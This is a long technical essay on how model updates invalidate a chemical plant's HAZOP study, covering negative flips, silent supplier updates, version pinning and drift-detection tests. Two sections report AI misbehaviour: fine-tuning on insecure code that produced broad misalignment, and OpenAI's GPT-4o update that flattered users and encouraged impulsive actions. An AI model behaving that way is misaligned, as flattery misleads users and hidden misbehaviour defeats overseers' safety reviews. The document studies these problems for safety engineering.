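| Update | Deviations | Causes | Likelihoods | Consequences | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and method | Stand | Check which sensor faults now mislead the model | Estimate again for each operating condition | Stand | Stand |
| New data | Stand | Reopen; the gaps in the data have moved | Estimate again, rare conditions first | Stand | Reopen if a safeguard supplied any of the data |
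| Fine-tuning | Stand | Reopen, including for conditions missing from the small dataset | Estimate again, not only for the behaviour being corrected | Stand | Reopen if a safeguard supplied any of the data |
| New architecture | Check timing, and rows left out earlier | Reopen | Start from nothing | Stand | Check for shared computers and power supplies |
| New inputs or tools | Add rows for each new signal | Reopen | Start from nothing for the new signals, estimate again for the old | Reopen if the model can act on more equipment | Reopen; an input may share a sensor with a safeguard |

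For fine-tuning, the table assumes that an update can change behaviour nobody meant to change. If an update changed only the behaviour it was meant to correct, the team would not need to re-examine the rest of the study.

### HILLS, a HAZOP for systems that learn

An ordinary worksheet gives the cause as "conditions absent from the training data" and goes no further, so a reader can't tell which causes a particular retraining affects. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, propose a method that records more. They call it HILLS, and demonstrate it on an underwater robot that finds a docking station with a camera and an image-recognition model. The team carries out a HAZOP at each of three levels:

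1. The system level covers the user, the hardware and the data transmission, much as an ordinary HAZOP would. "No action" on the data from the camera sends the robot off course, perhaps because a sensor has stopped transmitting. One remedy is a separate acoustic guidance system.
2. The lifecycle level treats the steps of building the model as nodes: data collection, labelling, preprocessing, hyperparameter setting (choosing the settings that govern training) and model deployment. "Wrong label" means that a person has mislabelled an image, which lowers the model's accuracy.
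3. The inner level looks inside the model. In a model of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger one, the team groups layers into functional blocks, such as feature extraction and object detection.

Qi and colleagues call the problems at the lower two levels latent hazards because they cause harm only through the system level. Some existing guide words have new meanings at these two levels. LESS and MORE refer to the amount of data, and PART OF refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. There are also five new guide words: WRONG for a wrong setting or value, INVALID for a value or data flow that may conflict with other components, INCOMPLETE for incomplete values, INCAPABLE for data that nobody can label, and PERTURBED for data that an attacker has altered.

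The new guide words seem useful, but there's little evidence that they are the right ones. Qi and colleagues developed them on a single robot and say that choosing guide words is quite subjective. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which adapts HAZOP to robots, notes that no systematic method exists for fitting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever chooses them. The links between the levels are also tentative. Qi and colleagues suggest connecting deviations that share a guide word, or using a probability model called a Bayesian network, but the probabilities in their example are only illustrative.

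When a model is updated, the levels are useful mainly because they separate entries that go out of date at different times. Retraining on new data means reviewing the lifecycle rows on collection, labelling and preprocessing again. A new architecture also removes the nodes of the inner level, because they were layers or blocks of the old model. Most of the system level remains valid after either change.

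But HILLS has no place for the update itself. The building steps in its published node list end at model deployment, and none of the nodes covers retraining. Qi and colleagues see HAZOP as something that a team normally does before a system goes into service, and the only later use they propose is after an accident. They leave the choice of nodes to the people studying each system, so the reactor's team could add a retraining node:

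| Deviation | What it would mean at the reactor |
|---|---|
| LESS data | Only 42 start-up samples, against about 240 before |
| WRONG label | The analyser reads low, and the new version learns the error |
| PART OF testing | The engineer tests the overall average but not start-up |
| OTHER THAN the tested version | Staff install the wrong file |

If the team had reviewed these rows before the engineer retrained the estimator, it would probably have found both the start-up problem and the lost safeguard. The rows describe the retraining procedure, so they could stay valid through several versions of the estimator.

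Someone in the HAZOP meeting has to know how the engineers trained the model. IChemE's *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024), the record of an expert roundtable, calls including the AI developer in HAZOPs a promising practice. It adds that this needs a high level of engagement from the developer, which could be hard to replicate at scale. Repeating the HAZOP for every update would take even more of the developer's time.

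### What if the study assumes the worst?

Qi and colleagues allow a team to skip the inner level if it can deal with every hazard at a higher level. A team could go further and never examine the model. It would assume that the estimator may output any value at any time, give it no credit for correct outputs, and make the plant safe with equipment that doesn't depend on it. The study would remain valid after every update because it already allows for any output a new version could produce.

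Process plants already work on a principle similar to that of a worst-case study. Jogia, Alexander and Garnett (2023), in *Ambiguous terminology for advanced control systems can impact the perception of risk*, describe the traditional arrangement as a basic control system that keeps the process within its limits and a separate, hard-wired emergency shutdown as the last line of defence. They worry that neural networks, which are harder to understand and therefore to analyse for safety, are replacing conventional control loops. A worst-case study avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on understanding the network.

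The reactor study holds up fairly well under this assumption. The team accepted the four-hourly samples by assuming that the feed valve was wide open, and no estimate, even one stuck at 0%, can make the controller open it further. The plant could even use those samples for training without invalidating the study, as long as it checks the analyser against reference samples and doesn't rely on disagreement with the estimator to reveal a fault.

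The plant then needs more safeguards. In the earlier calculation, a runaway was expected only once in 10,000 years, partly because the old estimator was dangerously wrong only once in ten. If the team has to expect a dangerous estimate every year, the laboratory and the trip reduce the expected frequency of a runaway only to once in 1,000 years. To get back to once in 10,000, the plant must add an independent safeguard that fails no more than one time in ten, such as a second analyser that can stop the feed. If dangerous estimates could come every month, the new safeguard could fail no more than about one time in 120.

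A worst-case study also can't give credit to safeguards that learn, because a monitor that may output anything may fail to raise an alarm when it should. Participants in the IChemE roundtable reported that AI was already widely used for monitoring processes and detecting problems early, and much less often for direct control. The plant also couldn't use improvements in the estimator's accuracy, however large, to justify running closer to the limit.

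For some systems, no amount of spending would be enough. If the study assumes that the underwater robot's image recognition could report anything, the acoustic guidance must be good enough to dock the robot safely on its own. Otherwise, the study must give credit to a particular version of the image recognition. Road vehicles have the same difficulty. The National Academies want a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead to slow down and approach until it can. That only works if the car's perception system reliably reports its own uncertainty, which a worst-case study can't assume.

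Even for the reactor, an update can go beyond what the team meant by "anything". The word covers any value of the outputs the team knew about, so it doesn't cover a new tool. It should also cover any sequence of values. A team that considered an estimate stuck at zero may not have considered one that swings between 0 and 10% every few minutes, making the feed valve open and close until it sticks. The National Academies warn that controllers learned by trial and error can behave unstably. With several outputs, the team would also have to consider combinations of them, and *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* notes that a HAZOP suffers from a combinatorial explosion when it includes too many deviations.

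The remaining safeguards also depend on people, who may come to trust the model even though the study assumed nothing about it. Jogia and colleagues asked chemical engineers to choose from a list of descriptions for two kinds of technology. About 41% associated "advanced control" with increased safety awareness, compared with 16% for "automation and digitalisation". The survey is weak evidence because it had only 24 complete responses, but such trust is a realistic possibility. After a year in which the laboratory and the estimator agreed, a manager might reasonably ask why the laboratory still takes six samples a day. AXA XL Risk Consulting counts less frequent sampling as a change that needs a review. If the plant treated the change as routine and sampled only every eight hours, unreacted feed could reach about 7.5% in the worst case.

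## Does an update change only the behaviour it was meant to change?

Suppose plant staff notice that the retrained estimator reads low at start-up. The engineer fine-tunes it on last year's 42 start-up samples, and the average start-up error falls from 9% of range back to 3%. The HAZOP team would save time by reopening only the entries about start-up, but this is safe only if the update was local, meaning that it changed the intended behaviour and nothing else.

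Reviewers of ordinary changes routinely rely on locality, as the team did when it traced the effect of the chlorine plant's coarser strainer to the pumps. A model has no equivalent of pipes that a reviewer could follow in the same way.

### One set of weights for every input

A toy estimator shows why. It has two inputs, the heat that the cooling water removes and the feed rate, each as a fraction of its normal value:

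estimate = −8 × heat + 12 × feed

In steady running both inputs are 1, so the estimate is 4%. At one moment during a start-up, the heat is 0.6 and the feed is 0.8, which gives an estimate of 4.8%. The laboratory measures 5.8%, so the estimate is one percentage point too low. A training step that removes this error changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the weights become −7.4 and 12.8. The start-up estimate is now 5.8%. But the same two weights are used in steady running, so the estimate there rises from 4% to 5.4%, although nothing in the reactor has changed.

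In general, a step that corrects an error e at input x moves the output at another input x′ by

e × (x · x′) / (x · x)

where x · x′ means multiplying the matching inputs and adding the results. Here that is 1 × 1.4 / 1, or 1.4 points. The side effect is zero only if x · x′ is zero, which won't happen for two conditions that put similar readings on the same instruments. In a neural network, the output's sensitivity to each weight takes the place of the inputs, and the formula is only approximate, but the weights are shared in the same way.

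If the engineer includes steady-running samples in the training, the program searches for weights that fit both conditions, and a model with many weights can usually find them. The correction then does little harm where samples are plentiful, but the output can still change where they are sparse because there is little data to constrain it.

Training a model on new data can make it lose earlier abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, tested several remedies on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network on two digits at a time over five rounds, and repeated the experiment 100 times. When they specified which pair an image came from, the methods designed to limit forgetting preserved accuracy on earlier digits. When the network had to recognise any digit seen so far,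 or sort odd digits from even ones without this information, average accuracy fell over the rounds.

### Correct answers that an upgrade loses

Full retraining on old and new data avoids the worst forgetting, and a new version usually has better average accuracy. But it can still get cases wrong that the old version got right, which researchers call negative flips. The negative flip rate is the probability that the new version is wrong, given that the old one was right.

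Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the rate for five pairs of successive versions of downloadable language models. These are some of their results:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | +8.2 points | 274 of 999 (27.4%) |
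| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Programming (HumanEval) | +6.1 points | 12 of 115 (10.4%) |

In the first row, the new version gained 520 questions and lost 274, but the accuracy figure shows only the net gain of 246.

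Some of these losses are less alarming than they look, because Qwen2 got only a third of the multiple-choice questions right and some of its correct answers were probably guesses. A different guess by the new version counts as a flip. The flips on these questions tended to be among answers that the old version was unsure of. In a random pair of one lost and one kept answer, the old version was less confident in the lost one 74–84% of the time, depending on the update. On the programming problems the figure was 44–64%, and chance would give 50%. Retesting only the cases where the old version was unsure would therefore miss many of the flips on some tasks.

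Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found smaller losses in a different task. They had language models grade how well a passage answers a search query, and updated the models while keeping the instructions fixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it got wrong 5.7% of the grades that 3.1 had got right. The loss from Llama 3 to 3.1 was 6.7%, although overall agreement rose sharply. The researchers also ran each version of a related model, Gemini Flash, three times. Overall agreement hardly varied between runs, so random variation doesn't explain the differences between versions' averages, but this check doesn't cover individual grades.

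They also found that the same update can improve a model for one use and make it worse for another. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, agreement with human graders on the 2019 test data fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under a single set of instructions. Under a second method, which scores each passage against a list of questions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A new version could therefore be better in general, as its supplier claims, but worse for a particular plant.

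A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Negative flips matter to a HAZOP because the team may have left a row out of the worksheet after the old version passed a single test, such as one with a faulty flow meter. The new version could fail that test even if its average score is better.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The side effects described so far are errors in the job the model was already doing, but language models can also change in ways unrelated to the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues (2025) with discovering this effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on computer code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly on a wide range of unrelated questions. The broad effect largely disappeared when they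 presented the same code as material for a security course, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would have missed the difference between the two training sets.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), other researchers have since reproduced the basic finding across model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods, including one that makes only a very small adjustment to the weights. A small change in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

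*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives evidence of how bad training data leads to broad misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same few directions in the model's internal activity, which existed before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced rates of up to 45.4%. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misbehaviour.

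It remains uncertain how general the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training could quickly reverse the misbehaviour, but when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length, most of that apparent recovery vanished. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varied across test questions and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. If that result holds up, engineers might one day be able to estimate an update's side effects in advance.

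None of this applies directly to the reactor's estimator, which outputs a single number, but it would matter if the plant fine-tuned a language model to advise operators. The experiments used deliberately bad examples. A plant would have no reason to choose such examples, but its old shift logs could contain bad practice that nobody noticed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning quickly eroded a model's safeguards even when the users meant no harm.

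### Methods that keep an update local

Side effects vary widely in size, and engineers can reduce them. In the table above, Qwen3 lost only 2.6% of its predecessor's correct answers in school mathematics. Training in the security-course version of Betley's experiment also mostly changed only the intended behaviour.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, reduced the number of negative flips in image recognition, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the updated one gets wrong. They trained a network on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and then a larger network on all 1,000. On the original categories the error rate fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the test images went from right to wrong, about one in twelve of those that the old network had got right.

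They then gave the new categories an artificial advantage during training and removed it afterwards, which left the old categories more clearly separated from the rest. They also trained the network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right, and to imitate a separately trained new network in the same way. Flips fell to between 3.5% and 3.8%, and errors on the original categories fell to below 20%. The method needs an extra training run and some tuning for each dataset, and about one in twenty of the old network's correct answers still flipped.

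Updating only part of a network doesn't confine the change to the intended behaviour either. When Ricci and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of another network to add categories, its predictions still flipped on 7.1% of test images. Their method reduced this to 3.3%.

A plant could instead keep the old version and use it for risky inputs. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of inputs that seemed most likely to flip. In one of their three trials accuracy rose by 1.8 points, in another it didn't change, and in the third it fell by 0.3 points. Using the old version also loses some of the new version's correct answers.

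*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a design that leaves the model's answers unchanged and adds only the option of giving no answer. Such an update can't make a correct estimate wrong, but it can withhold one. The reactor's controller would then need a safe response to a missing estimate, and the HAZOP team would have to study NO estimate as a deviation.

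Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a range for each weight such that the model's average score on a chosen test can't fall below a set minimum while every weight stays within its range. If an update moves a weight outside its range, they move it back to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training method. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a similar idea to control policies that learn by trial and error, keeping later training inside a region of weights where every policy meets the safety specification on the original task.

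These guarantees cover only the property someone chose to protect. In the experiments of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, that property was average accuracy, which could hide poor accuracy during the reactor's start-up. The calculated bounds also become looser in deeper networks, and the early layers may be almost unable to change.

The guarantee also needs enough test samples. For a failure rate, the usual bound adds a margin of √(ln(1/β) / 2N) to the measured rate, where N is the number of independent samples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With the reactor's 42 start-up samples and β = 5%, the margin is 19 percentage points, so even if none of the sampled estimates were dangerous, the plant could claim only that fewer than 19% of start-up estimates are. A sharper formula for samples without any failures gives about 7%. To get below 1%, the plant would need about 300 samples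 without a failure, which would take seven years of start-ups. Even seven years is optimistic, because samples from the same start-up aren't independent.

A simpler way to guarantee that an update for start-up does not change the estimates in steady running is to use a separate estimator for each. Retraining the start-up estimator would leave every weight of the other unchanged. The plant would need a reliable way to switch between them, and the HAZOP team would have to examine the switch too.

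### Better components in a worse system

Even if an update improves a model, the rest of the plant may depend on the old version's errors. Suppose the old estimator read half a percentage point high in winter, and the operators learned to raise the controller's target to 4.5% in cold weather so that the true level stayed at 4%. If the new version reads correctly and the operators still raise the target, the true level rises to 4.5% and the safety margin shrinks.

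The plant could update the habit along with the model, but Wang and Machida show in *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems* that even adapting the next component may not be enough. They studied systems in which one model passes its output to another, and they use the term "entangled enhancement" for an update that improves the first model without benefiting the system as a whole.

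Their first system detects cars from a pair of camera images. The first network estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts sideways between the left and right images. Nearer objects shift more, so the system can convert disparity into distance and build a cloud of points in three dimensions. The second network finds cars in the cloud. Wang and Machida trained two versions of the first network, one to minimise errors in distance and the other to minimise errors in disparity, and treated the second version as the update. The table gives the average disparity error of each version:

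| Distance from the cameras | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 10–20 m | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Over 20 m | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| All distances | 1.28 | 1.21 |

Wang and Machida then trained a new car detector on each version's output. The score for locating cars in three dimensions fell from 44.75 to 42.62 out of 100, and three other detection scores fell by two to three points. Their explanation is that cars are usually some distance away, so the improvement at close range helped little. The choice of disparity error as the measure probably contributed too. Distance is proportional to the reciprocal of disparity, so the same disparity error produces sixteen times as large a distance error at 40 m as at 10 m.

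Wang and Machida's second system sorted 354,211 sentences from the Chinese social network Weibo into eight subjects. The first model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the second combined these with word statistics to choose a subject. Replacing the first model with a more advanced one raised that model's accuracy from 0.869 to 0.873, but the system's final accuracy fell from 0.924 to 0.921. For sentences about crime, the first model's accuracy rose from 0.864 to 0.872, while the system's fell from 0.917 to 0.860.

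In the car system, a reviewer would have found the problem by testing the first network separately at each distance. In the text system, the first model improved on the subject where the final result worsened most, so only a test of the whole system could reveal the loss.

Neither update was ordinary retraining, because neither used newer data. The car system's update used a different training objective, and the text system's used a different network. The results therefore show what can happen when a plant replaces a model, but not how often routine retraining causes the same trouble. Wang and Machida report no repeat runs, so the fall of 0.003 in overall text accuracy could be chance. The fall of 0.057 for crime is harder to attribute to chance, although they don't say how many sentences about crime they tested.

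They also calculated when it is worth retraining the first of two connected models. A progressive policy retrains it whenever its own performance falls below a threshold, even if the final output is still acceptable. A conservative policy waits until the final output fails. They assumed a 75% chance that retraining the first model keeps an acceptable output acceptable, and a 50% chance that it restores a failed one. The progressive policy mostly kept the system working for a larger share of the time, while the conservative one gave longer periods between failures. When they lowered the first probability from 75% to about 10%, the progressive policy was worse on both measures. A plant would have to estimate its own probabilities before using the result.

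### A review confined to one node

At the reactor, the obvious place to review an update is the node for the signal from the estimator to the controller. Even within that node, a review of start-up alone could go wrong, because fine-tuning for start-up may have changed the estimates in steady running. To keep the steady-running entries, the team needs steady-running test results from the new version. These should include the average error and the individual cases the team relied on, such as the faulty flow meter.

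An update can also cause trouble in other nodes. Suppose the estimate also sets the steam supply to a column that removes unreacted feed from the product. If the new version reads 1.8 points low at start-up, the column gets too little steam, and unreacted feed reaches the product tank, where it can react without cooling. The worksheet row for LESS steam to the column might list a stuck steam valve as the cause, but not the estimator. A review confined to the estimator's node would not revisit that row.

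Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026) describe the same pattern in robots that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. The model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. They conclude that a safety analysis has to follow predictions through the decisions that depend on them. They also warn that if the parts that predict and the parts that choose actions share data or internal representations, one fault can affect several functions at once, which is called common-mode failure.

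A reviewer can trace the estimate through the plant in the usual way, because the drawings show which controllers receive it. The reviewer can stop at equipment that doesn't use the estimate, such as the reactor's independent temperature trip. But the drawings wouldn't show the operators' habit of raising the target in winter. To find that, the reviewer would have to ask the operators what they have learned to correct for.

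## What if the operator is not told that the model has changed?

The engineer who retrained the estimator filed no change request, but he knew he had changed the model. When a supplier changes a model on its own computers, nobody at the plant makes a decision that could lead to a change request.

Suppose the invented plant struggles to get laboratory results to the control room within 30 minutes, as the HAZOP's action column requires. The chemists write short reports in free text, so the plant pays a software company for a language model that reads each report and posts the percentage of unreacted feed on the operators' display. One night a report gives 4.6%, then 5.4% for a repeat sample, with a note to use the repeat. The version the plant tested would have posted 5.4%, and the operators would have stopped the feed. The company has since replaced that version, and the new one posts 4.6%.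 In the HAZOP team's worst case, the true level reaches 5.4 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 6.75% before the next result arrives, just past the limit.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour for users and is not publicly disclosed. A plant needs a stricter standard of disclosure, because the HAZOP still goes out of date if the supplier posts a notice on a web page that nobody at the plant reads.

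### A new model under the old name

A plant's software reaches a hosted model by sending the model's name with each request. Some names are aliases, which the supplier points at whichever version it currently recommends. Others, called snapshots, are supposed to refer to one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall found that one alias from the Chinese company DeepSeek had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A plant that uses an alias has in effect accepted every future version.

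The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 without announcing it, because it expected the effect to be subtle. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

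OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future. In October 2026 it replaced the version of GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT's free plan, three weeks after introducing it, and announced the change. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version gave answers about 12% shorter and made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart in a technical addendum. A customer who read only the headline about shorter, less flattering answers would have missed the increase in errors, which matters most to a plant.

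Researchers have argued about such changes since 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several sets of test questions. Abraham and Bucknall cite their work as evidence that deployed models drift. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, say that the versions were explicitly different. If so, the tests compared two labelled releases and can't show that a model changed while its name stayed the same.

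### The same weights, served differently

A supplier can also alter a model's answers without changing its weights. It can change the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), the safety filters, the software that runs the model, or the routing that determines which computer handles a request.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults of this kind in the service behind its Claude models. On 5 August 2025 the company began misrouting some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model until 29 August, when a routine change to the load balancing made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the figure was 16%. A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third appeared during an attempted repair, when engineers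 removed an old workaround that they thought they no longer needed and exposed a deeper fault.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company opened an investigation in late August. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it had found the causes by 12 September, and it published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

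Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to three changes in the product. None of them affected customers who called the models directly. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning and told users so in the product. It then introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and later added an instruction to keep answers short. That instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set run during the investigation showed a 3% drop.

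These are the dates in the two companies' accounts:

| Change | Began | Company's fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Fault exposed by removing the workaround | 25 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 10 and 18 |
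| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The table lists only changes that a supplier noticed and chose to write about, so it probably understates how long such changes last. Millions of people use these services, and many of them complained, but a plant with an unusual task might be the only customer with a particular problem.

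Routing can also depend on what the user writes. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that automated checks may send requests that look like cybersecurity work, including some legitimate ones, to an older model, GPT-5.2. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company as planning to add notices for affected users. An engineer asking how to protect the reactor's control network could therefore have received answers from a model the plant never chose.

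### Retired versions and products that update themselves

Suppliers eventually withdraw old model versions. If requests then fail, the deviation is NO, and somebody investigates. If the supplier redirects the requests to a newer model, the deviation is OTHER THAN, and the display looks normal. Abraham and Bucknall report that the hosting company Groq redirects requests for some older Llama models in this way.

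The date a model is withdrawn can depend on where the plant buys it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September, 143 days later.

A plant may not know which model an embedded product uses. An analyser or a maintenance package can contain a model that the vendor updates over the internet, sometimes without saying so. Bradley's trade-press article *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* treats any retraining by a vendor as functionally a new model, even if the product's version number stays the same. There seem to be no published accounts of these updates as detailed as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it's hard to say how often they cause trouble.

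### Pinning a version

One defence against this is to pin the model, which means requesting a snapshot instead of an alias. Abraham and Bucknall studied nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to.

Pinning a model version also works only until the supplier retires it. In September 2025, the supplier Cohere retired a model whose name dates it to March 2024, about 18 months earlier. If every version lasted that long, a plant that pinned each one on the day of its release would still have to change models three times between five-yearly revalidations.

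A dated name doesn't keep everything around the weights the same, either. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months and recorded the code that OpenAI attached to each reply to identify the system configuration. The four dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so a new one could mean only that a different machine gave the same answer. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one supplier's address) and found no suspected changes, although their method flagged only large shifts. Perhaps most of the reconfigurations hardly affected the answers. OpenAI has since deprecated the code, so customers are losing this limited evidence of configuration changes.

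There are better ways to pin a model. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model by a hash, a string calculated from the files' contents, so altering any file would change the hash. A plant that runs a downloaded model on its own computer can do the same check itself. Ristea and Mavroudis also describe attestation, in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings that produced it. Attestation needs the supplier's cooperation, and they say the key management it requires doesn't yet exist for AI systems.

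### Asking the supplier for notice

Bradley advises laboratories to have their contracts require the vendor to give advance notice of any update, documents explaining what changed and why, and a set period before the update reaches the system in use. He also suggests checking from time to time that the vendor complies.

A supplier can only warn customers about changes it knows about. Anthropic didn't know about the misrouted requests on 5 August, so it could not have warned customers. Its load-balancing change on 29 August was deliberate, but seemed too routine to mention. A contract could require notice of routine changes too, though a plant might then receive more notices than it could review.

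Operators can't rely on published change logs to learn of a change. Eight of the nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall studied kept one, mostly to record launches and prices. At most four recorded changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two marked changes relevant to safety. Asking the supplier may not help either. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and the other two said they couldn't share details. One of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

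### Testing for a change

A plant can also look for changes itself, most simply by sending the model the same inputs every day and comparing its answers with those from the version that the HAZOP team considered. The invented plant might use 50 old laboratory reports, including several with repeat samples.

This works well for a change that affects every request, but less well for a partial fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, 50 test reports a day would hit the fault about once every two and a half days, and the answer might still be right. An occasional wrong answer is also easy to dismiss as chance. At 16%, about eight of the 50 would go to the wrong server. In Anthropic's case, follow-up requests also tended to return to the same wrong server, so the plant's real reports could have gone there while its test reports went to a good one.

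Regular testing would cost a plant little. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The plant also has less to test than the suppliers, who have to cover everything users might do, and it can take its test inputs from the HAZOP worksheet. It should check its contract first, because six of the nine suppliers in Abraham and Bucknall's study had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read that way.

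A statistical test can detect smaller changes. Chauvin and colleagues use the probabilities that a language model calculates for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one:

1. Send the letter "x" many times, ask for a single token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests.
2. Later, send the same requests again.
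3. Average the recorded values for each token in both batches, and calculate S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i and n is the number of tokens.
4. Mix the replies from both batches, split them at random into two groups and recalculate S. Repeat this many times. If the random groups hardly ever differ as much as the real batches did, conclude that something changed.

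In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a small multiple-choice test. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No supplier confirmed any of them. All but three involved models whose weights anyone can download, so even a model with public weights may change when someone else runs it.

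False alarms limit how often a plant can act on such a test. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the real rate of change is 0.86 a year, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this by flagging only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. Their method can't identify what changed, and it needs probabilities that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned.

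Other tests need only the text of the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared samples from commercial endpoints with samples from the Llama weights that Meta had released. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave measurably different answers. A supplier might cause such a difference by, for example, storing the weights at lower precision to save money.

Much of the later work aims to catch suppliers who sell one model and serve another, and treats other differences as noise. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged honest suppliers 67% of the time when they had added their own system prompt, and offers a method that lowers this rate to 7%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test that flagged a substituted model in 78% of trials, but flagged the same model with slightly different randomness settings in only 8%.

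These are improvements for a customer worried about fraud. A HAZOP team, however, needs a test that detects a new system prompt, because the prompt could change how the model reads a repeat sample. A plant that bought one of these tests could get a clean result every day while the supplier rewrote the prompt, so the older test's "false" alarms would be more useful to it.

### Who is responsible?

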